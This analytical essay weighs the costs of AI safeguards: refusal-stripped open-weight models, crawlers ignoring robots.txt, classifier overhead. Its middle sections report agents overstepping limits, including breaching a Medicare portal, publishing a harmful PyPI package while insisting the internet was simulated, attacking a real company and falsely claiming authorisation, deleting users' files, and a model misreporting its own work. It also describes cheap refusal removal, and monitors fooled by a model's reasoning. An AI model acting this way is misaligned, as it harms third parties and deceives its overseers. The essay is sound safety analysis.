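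Poor personalisation can make a phishing email more suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), models wrote emails based on people's public social media posts. Participants found these less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. But seven of the ten most suspicious AI-written emails were only weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compares messages with four levels of detail about the recipient's workplace, and cautions that messages that are cheap to write are not necessarily convincing. Participants in that survey knew the messages were fake and only said what they would do, so their answers do not measure actual click rates.

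Better aim can spare bystanders when a weapon or a worm has a legitimate target. A scammer has no legitimate targets, so a filter that separates people who will pay from people who won't makes the scam more accurate but not more discriminating. The people it filters out would have lost some time, while the people it selects may lose their savings.

Suppose AI improves the strict filter in the earlier example so that it finds 90% of the payers instead of 30%, while f stays at 0.0001 and C at $20. The scammer's profit rises from $58,000 to $178,000, and the number of victims from 30 to 90. The old filter missed 70 people who would have paid, and they kept their money only because finding them cost too much. Once conversations are cheap, a looser filter also finds most of them, and it takes up the time of thousands of others.

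## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

A scammer who asks a commercial chatbot for help may get a refusal, a trained behaviour in which a model declines requests it classifies as harmful. Refusal is a kind of discrimination, because the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The scammer can instead download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, or download a copy with them already removed. This cruder copy is usually free and has much the same abilities as the original, so the two differ mainly in how well they discriminate.

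### Adding refusals and removing them

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when a developer trains it on trillions of words. The developer trains it to refuse requests later. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A model that refuses to explain something therefore often still contains the information.

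Removing a model's refusals takes far less labour than training them in. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, describes "legions of workers" who teach the big companies' models when and how to decline. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites one team that stripped most protections from a large model for under $200, using technology available in 2024. Another team needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Those teams knew a good deal about machine learning, but automated tools have since replaced much of that skill, and the process can take a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do what had been a job for senior specialists.

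Some people may weaken refusals by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which further training on harmless data weakened them. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and were able to tamper with all of them.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals may not work on the largest models and often makes them perform worse. Sokhansanj, however, found little damage in 20 altered models small enough to run on high-end home computers, where only about 3% of answers were errors or nonsense. These models complied with 80% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19% for five ordinary models. Without one unusually lax model, the ordinary average would be about 14%. The altered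 models therefore still discriminate somewhat, and the ordinary ones do so imperfectly.

In the earlier condition for removing a check, R/n + b + qS < m, the running cost m is about zero for refusals, because refusing takes no more computing power than answering. Removing refusals therefore saves no money, and the condition holds only when b is negative, meaning that refusals block something the holder wants. The crude version costs slightly more to make, because someone has to produce the original and then alter it.

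### What 10a Labs counted

In September 2026, the AI security company 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a count of altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Researchers searched for repositories (pages where people publish their files) dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. A language model sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. It classed 3,471 as original altered models and 8,164 (2.4 per original) as repackaged copies, which people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. The remaining 725 were either blends of altered models with other models or harmful training data.

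At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all copies. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people.

Producers published about 89 originals a month until an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, producers using other methods published about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average. The tool probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it. The earlier average also covers 22 months, so monthly output may already have been growing before the tool appeared.

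The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. Chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware. It considered the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

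*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a much lower malicious share. Two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications and judged that 14 (6%) were built for malicious services. All 14 involved role-play or stories with sexual or offensive content, including one that imitates Hitler. The reviewers considered most of the others benign. The mix of applications may have changed since then, but the two teams also used different criteria for what counts as malicious.

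10a Labs did not check its classifier against human judgement, so nobody knows how many repositories it misclassified. The study counted repositories, and several can contain the same model. It left out private copies and other hosting sites, including Chinese ones. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the study probably missed many applications in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For 21% of the originals, the researchers found no sign of which removal technique the producer had used, so the tool's share is also uncertain.

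### Whether altered models spread faster

The number of repositories shows how many altered models people publish, but not how many people use them. The ratio of 2.4 copies per original is also hard to interpret, because volunteers repackage ordinary models too and 10a Labs did not calculate the ratio for those. One of the three biggest copiers has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which appear in the study as copies of altered models.

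Download figures are more useful. The table gives those from the two 2025 studies, a 2026 count by the security company ThreatDown, and Casper and colleagues' figure for one ordinary model.

| Source | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 altered repositories | 43.1 million in total |
| Sokhansanj | One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 million in total |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models without safeguards | About 179 million in total |
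| ThreatDown | More than 6,000 altered models | 22 million in 30 days |
| Casper and colleagues | One ordinary model, gpt-oss-120b | More than 3 million a month |

By September 2025, thousands of altered model repositories together had barely more downloads than one popular ordinary model, though figures were missing for about 10% of the altered ones. Lin and colleagues' data give a much larger total (their average of 15,461 downloads multiplied by the number of models), but it is a poor measure of how far altered models have spread. Ten models account for nearly half of that total, and some of those are unaltered originals, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without any moderation.

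Use has probably grown quickly since then. ThreatDown's monthly figure is about half of Sokhansanj's all-time total, although the two counts used different search terms. ThreatDown's figure is only about seven times the monthly figure for gpt-oss-120b alone.

Download figures don't show how many people use a model, because someone who runs it on a series of rented computers may download it each time. They also leave out people who use a model through a company's website, which is common for ordinary models and rare for altered ones. Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on a large service that provides access to many companies' models. Download figures therefore probably overstate the altered models' share of all use.

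On this evidence, altered models are spreading faster than they used to, but ordinary ones are still far ahead. These figures don't show whether an altered model spreads faster than its original, because none of the studies followed both from the day of release.

Even good figures on use would not measure harm, because a few users could cause most of it. The evidence on criminal use is thin. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. NPR reports that on one cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool for removing refusals to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls.

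### Easy installation and lasting copies

New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool appeared. This faster growth coincided with improvements to a separate online library from which users can install a model with a single command. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mention this library, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use one family of altered models, which the library offers by default.

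10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easy models are to install than on how many models there are. This makes sense, because someone building a chatbot needs only one model that works. However, the timing is only suggestive, because the study did not count applications built on ordinary models, which may have increased just as quickly.

Copying also makes altered models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies remain under other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites, and no website can delete a copy on someone's own computer. After the researchers had collected their data, an account that had made 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies of its models remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms.

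A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people have already downloaded the weights.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one altered model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. More than 6,500 altered models had been available on the site in July 2026. Three accounts make half of the copies. Acting against them would reduce supply more than acting against a few of the roughly 1,000 producers, at least until other people took over the copying.

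### The case for unrestricted models

Many people have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Security researchers use such models to look for weaknesses, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. To learn how dangerous an open-weight model could become, developers have to test it with its safeguards removed. Refusals of harmless requests add to the demand.

The developer of a tool that removes refusals told NPR that AI is a tool for finding and processing information, like a search engine, and that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable. He also warned that giving only the powerful unrestricted models "will lock in power structures forever". His argument has some merit, because a company can run its own model without the refusals it imposes on everyone else.

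Removing an open-weight model's refusals helps only with requests that the original would decline. It adds no privacy, because an unaltered model on someone's own computer also works without the internet, so no company sees what its user asks about an illness, a divorce or an employer. Much independent research also needs only open weights. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best available.

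Many of those requests are for sexual content, and about 21% of the models Lin and colleagues identified advertise it. Much of this content may harm nobody except perhaps the user, but some of it depicts the sexual abuse of children. An altered model is therefore not harmful in itself, and the number of such models is a poor measure of the harm to other people.

### Safeguards that survive a download

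Developers can try to preserve a model's legitimate uses by filtering only dangerous material out of its training data. The aim is a model that answers requests without refusing but can't help with the most dangerous ones, because it never learned how. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the model slightly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then decided which of those to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour, not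 counting staff. The filters also removed many harmless documents, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant kind of text, more than ten times what the other safeguards withstood. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the number originally used to train each model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to train a model.

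A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes such text, made this harder. But none of the combinations of safeguards they tried held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied the information in the prompt. They note that a person who can find the information may not need the model's help.

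Newer work has made filtering harder to undo, at least in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training as it did after a leading method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining.

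Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that pushed the model away from some of the removed text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.1 million tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Still, by a standard rule of thumb, training a billion-parameter model on 2.1 million tokens takes less than a minute on one H100 and costs less than five cents. The token count somewhat understates the protection, because the model remained worse at medical questions than the merely filtered one even after considerably more training.

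Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had little effect on their other abilities. Further training on the missing proteins, at a cost of $47 to $79, restored what the largest model, with three billion parameters, had lost. The cost rose with the size of the model, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Training data may be a bigger obstacle than money, but most of the relevant protein data is already public.

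Filtering raises R, the one-off cost of removal in the removal condition. This will not deter an operator willing to pay $80, and if that operator publishes the result, R falls to almost nothing for everyone else. But someone who removes refusals to get a more compliant chatbot has no reason to collect dangerous biology texts and train a model on them. Filtering could therefore keep dangerous knowledge out of most altered models in circulation, even if it cannot stop a determined group.

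Filtering works only for some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can produce lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter could weaken both. There is even less to filter out for fraud, because a model that can write a friendly, persuasive message about a harmless topic already has most of what a scammer needs.

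## Crawlers and agents that do not check what they are allowed to do

People who want an uncensored model have to remove a check, whereas much of the software that collects text for training models skips a far simpler one. It doesn't consult robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors may fetch.

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the robots.txt file in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published a formal standard for it in 2022. A crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) is supposed to request this file before anything else on a site. It looks for rules addressed to its own name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler, and if it finds none, it follows the rules addressed to all crawlers. Each rule allows or forbids addresses that start with certain characters, and if two rules conflict, the longer, more specific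 one applies. Crawlers may fetch everything on a site that has no robots.txt, but they should stay away if a server failure prevents them from getting the file.

A crawler that fetches 10,000 pages a day from a site needs only one extra request to read the site's robots.txt file, and programmers can use free code to interpret it. F and m are therefore both close to zero in the operator's condition, but b is negative because an obedient crawler gives up data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a large public collection of web text. Within about a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of its text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

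Compliance is also voluntary. According to the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a server will normally deliver a forbidden page to any program that requests it. A crawler can give a false name or pose as an ordinary browser, so its operator runs little risk of a penalty.

### How many crawlers ignore the file

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025, one visit in 31 to its customers' sites came from an AI bot, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. TollBit profits from alarm about crawlers, and its customers are presumably the publishers who mind them most. Violations can also rise without any change in crawlers' behaviour, because a crawler that never reads robots.txt breaks more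 rules as site owners forbid more pages.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a study by Duke University researchers with no product to sell, found a similar problem. The researchers changed the robots.txt rules on university websites and watched how crawlers responded. The stricter the rules, the less crawlers obeyed them, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search engines, rarely requested the robots.txt file at all.

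Site owners used to have a reason to welcome crawlers, because search engines sent them readers. In mid-2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, estimated that Google fetched 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells tools that block crawlers, and its method misses some visitors who arrive from apps, but these facts could hardly explain a gap this large.

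Crawlers cost the sites they visit money and take up their operators' time. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, said one faulty crawler cost it more than $5,000 in May 2024 by downloading 73 terabytes, often fetching the same files repeatedly. After it blocked AI crawlers, daily downloads of its files fell from 800 to 200 gigabytes, saving about $1,500 a month. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots (not only AI ones) accounted for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because bots tend to read obscure pages that its nearby servers have not cached. Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fending off crawlers took 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week.

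Read the Docs paid about 7 cents per gigabyte, so serving a 100-kilobyte page cost it less than a thousandth of a cent. Crawlers do damage by requesting pages in large volumes, and by requesting pages that a server has to generate anew for each visitor, as code-hosting sites often do. Robots.txt does little to limit volume because the standard has no rule about how fast a crawler may request pages.

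### Making crawlers pay

Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began testing a system that lets owners set a price per visit and blocks crawlers that don't pay. A hundredth of a cent per page would more than cover the bandwidth in the Read the Docs example, and the crawler's operator would then have to account for a cost that had fallen on the site. But only crawlers that identify themselves can pay, and one that successfully poses as a person still gets everything free, so charging depends on how well sites can block disguised crawlers.

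Blocking can also lead to disputes about what counts as a crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare had set up new websites that forbade all crawlers, and Perplexity's service could still answer questions about them. Cloudflare said that ChatGPT stopped when it met the same prohibition. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler.

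Small sites often use Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso wrote in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded her server. Before showing a page, Anubis makes the visitor's browser find a number that, when combined with text from the site and put through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with several zeros. The browser can only find this number by guessing, which takes 16^d guesses on average for d zeros in base 16, or 65,536 for four zeros. When GNOME, a free software project, installed Anubis, only 3% of some 81,000 requests in two and a half hours passed the test.

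The security researcher Tavis Ormandy pointed out that the puzzle hardly raises the cost of mass crawling, which is its purpose. At two million guesses a second, a processor finds the required four zeros in about 0.03 seconds. It could solve a million puzzles in about nine hours, for less than a dollar. Anubis probably works because most crawlers do not run the programs embedded in web pages, and would have to switch to slower software that does. Site owners who use it are therefore also relying on a crude test, which wrongly turns away readers who have disabled such programs in their browsers.

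### Permission without a file

Google generally does not apply robots.txt when one of its tools fetches a page at a user's request, for the same reason Perplexity gives. Software agents also often act at users' request, but robots.txt does not cover whether they may edit a page, cancel a booking or try to get past an access restriction.

ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. It reserved them earlier than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Developers also reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their own files and databases, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. Customers who lose a database have reason to demand a more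 careful agent, but a customer who gets into a full gym class may not notice that anything went wrong.

The agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 also had a harmless task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research institute. It then entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

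OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened, in an email to an address for tips from the public. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called it "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two more incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose for months. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with their tasks.

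### Tests that reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, provides the most detailed evidence of how agents misjudge permission. It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find hidden information on a practice machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to attack.

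In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new packages, and PyPI removed it within an hour. The model kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), took such statements largely at face value. The company later concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing.

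To test this, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also reran the moment just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. Its acknowledgments that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% of reruns, but it went ahead about as often. An unmistakable statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by that route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

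Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway, downloading users' data and deleting an account. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it answered in 75% of cases that it was authorised, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

More proof that the company was real barely changed Opus 4.7's behavior. It interacted with the company's site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% originally. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was just reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently not considered whether it had permission until the notice or instruction prompted it to.

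These percentages come from reruns of a few unusual transcripts, graded mostly by other models, so they don't reliably show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret its failures, though it has given METR, an independent research group, access to the transcripts. Outside testers have seen similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its security tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

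### Why judgement costs more than a file check

A crawler can check rules that the site's owner has already written down, but an agent often has to infer what its user would want and what other people would allow from instructions that mention neither. A user who asks an agent to "research medicine spending" does not list the sources that are off limits, because a person would not need to be told. Writing out the limits of every task would take users much of the time they hoped to save.

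Training makes it harder for agents to judge whether a system is real, because developers train them mainly in simulations. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 situations of a certain kind in a model's training were simulated, and the model now sees evidence that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the system is real are then 50 to 999, or a chance of about 5%. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation for much the same reason. But a 5% chance of attacking a stranger is far too high when the alternative is failing an exercise. At one point Mythos 5 gave an estimate of 5%, and when asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% instead of stopping.

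An agent that asks its user whenever it is unsure takes longer to finish a task. If it asks about 10 of 200 steps and each answer takes two minutes, the user spends 20 minutes answering. If the user has gone home, the agent waits until morning.

Caution also makes agents abandon tasks needlessly, which is expensive when few tasks are risky. Suppose one task in 1,000 would lead an agent somewhere it should not go, and a check catches 95% of these while wrongly stopping 2% of the rest. In 100,000 tasks, the check prevents 95 intrusions and stops 1,998 harmless tasks. If each needless stop costs the user $10, preventing an intrusion costs about $210. That is much less than the cost of a government inquiry, but the user pays it to prevent harm that would mostly have fallen on someone else.

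Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure, and one without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake, doubts that they caused laziness, and says their removal probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

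### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was also less honest about what it had and had not done, and more prone to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

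That summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August while it tightened security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

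A developer will therefore sometimes make sacrifices for better judgement, even in a race. This does not show that OpenAI did so for the sake of outsiders. Customers also suffer when an agent lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so b was probably large, and qS was probably large too after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. OpenAI may also have sacrificed little, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

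### Remedies for choice and for failure

When a crawler ignores robots.txt, its operator has usually chosen to let it. The operator could add the check in an afternoon, so better software or clearer rules would change little. Blocking crawlers or charging for access can work, because both reduce what the operator gains from ignoring the file. Penalties can also work where someone can trace the crawler. The faulty crawler at Read the Docs was an exception, since its operator gained nothing from downloading the same files twice.

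The developers did not intend their agents to be crude. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, wanted files from Medicare. A fine can't teach a model to recognise a boundary, but it can persuade the developer to spend more on training and supervision. Some remedies take little effort. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. After three more steps of its own work, the effect had faded to 40%, so an agent would need such reminders often. Another Claude model attacked strangers after its practice machine shut down. In reruns where the instructions let it give up without penalty, it always quit within four steps of finding the machine gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command to do so did not work.

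Website owners could help by posting notices that agents can read, like robots.txt, since a notice stopped most of Opus 4.7's attacks. This would work only on agents trained to respect such notices, and the history of robots.txt suggests that some operators would ignore them.

Developers also need barriers that do not depend on the agent's judgement. OpenAI now isolates its models more strictly, monitors everything they do and requires an alignment test before its staff may use a new model, according to the OpenAI safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Monitors can fail in the same way as agents. One Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

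## Safeguards on hosted models and their falling cost

A monitor that reads everything a model does needs its own computing power, and the company running the model pays for it on every exchange, though nearly all are harmless. A company that hosts a model, keeping it on its own servers and letting people use it over the internet, can also attach a safeguard classifier. The classifier screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks harmful exchanges. The cost of running the classifier is m in the operator's condition. For Anthropic's classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction, m fell within a year from about 24% of the cost of running the model to about 1%.

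### How the cost fell

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the older system. The researchers started with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote large numbers of examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. This keeps the fixed cost F down, because nobody has to collect real conversations about weapons. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and trains again.

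In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused far more ordinary traffic.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs, starting with their own version of the older system.

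| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Built-in detector, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A classifier that read the request and the answer together halved the failure rate but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front, which reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the better classifier. The cheaper classifier can have a very low threshold for suspicion, because a harmless exchange it flags by mistake gets a second look rather than a refusal.

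The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic to the second, so running both costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second on everything. That accounts for a factor of about 2.3 in the 5.4-fold saving between the second and third rows of the table, and newer, more efficient software accounts for the rest. OpenAI's systems similarly use a fast classifier to pick out conversations on dangerous subjects for a slower one to examine.

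The first stage now made up 77% of the cost (0.33 out of 0.43), so any further large saving had to come from there. The researchers replaced it with a probe, a detector that reuses calculations the model makes anyway. As a language model writes each token, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and these numbers depend on what the conversation is about. Normally the computer discards them after use. A probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

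p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

Here h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and c is a constant. The system averages the score over many tokens so that one alarming word doesn't stop an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many, because it has to process the whole conversation itself. In an earlier, similar experiment, Anthropic researchers found that their best method added only as much computation as one more layer of the model would.

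In the final design, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. This works better than either detector alone because they tend to make different mistakes. For instance, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The final design uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the second row. Multiplying the original overhead of 23.7% by the 3.5% in the table gives a new overhead of about 0.8%. This is only an estimate, since the two figures come from tests on different base models, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, because the separate classifier uses the same amount whichever model it guards.

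Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. The final design refused slightly more than the two before it.

These rates are all low, but most of the refusals are probably mistakes. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic blocks 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon (an invented figure), at least 49 of the 50 blocked exchanges would be harmless. The same share of errors would be appalling in a drone, but a mistaken refusal only denies someone an answer.

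The lower cost would matter little if the new system were easier to defeat. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 to get past it, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions, but there was one serious failure, which the researchers define as getting answers to more than five of the eight in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

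At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%. The test is therefore good evidence that the cheap system is roughly as strong as the expensive one, and weaker evidence that it is stronger. The result also depends on who is trying, since experts outside the bounty programme fully defeated the two-classifier design, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

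### Blocking a whole subject

Safeguards can be crude too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost every question about biology, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could have substantially helped someone make a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A weaker Claude model answered the blocked requests, though probably less well.

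According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, went to the weaker model. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends the decision, arguing that the practical alternative to sending perhaps 5% of requests elsewhere was using the weaker model all the time. This is a good argument for most customers, but biologists gained almost nothing from the release.

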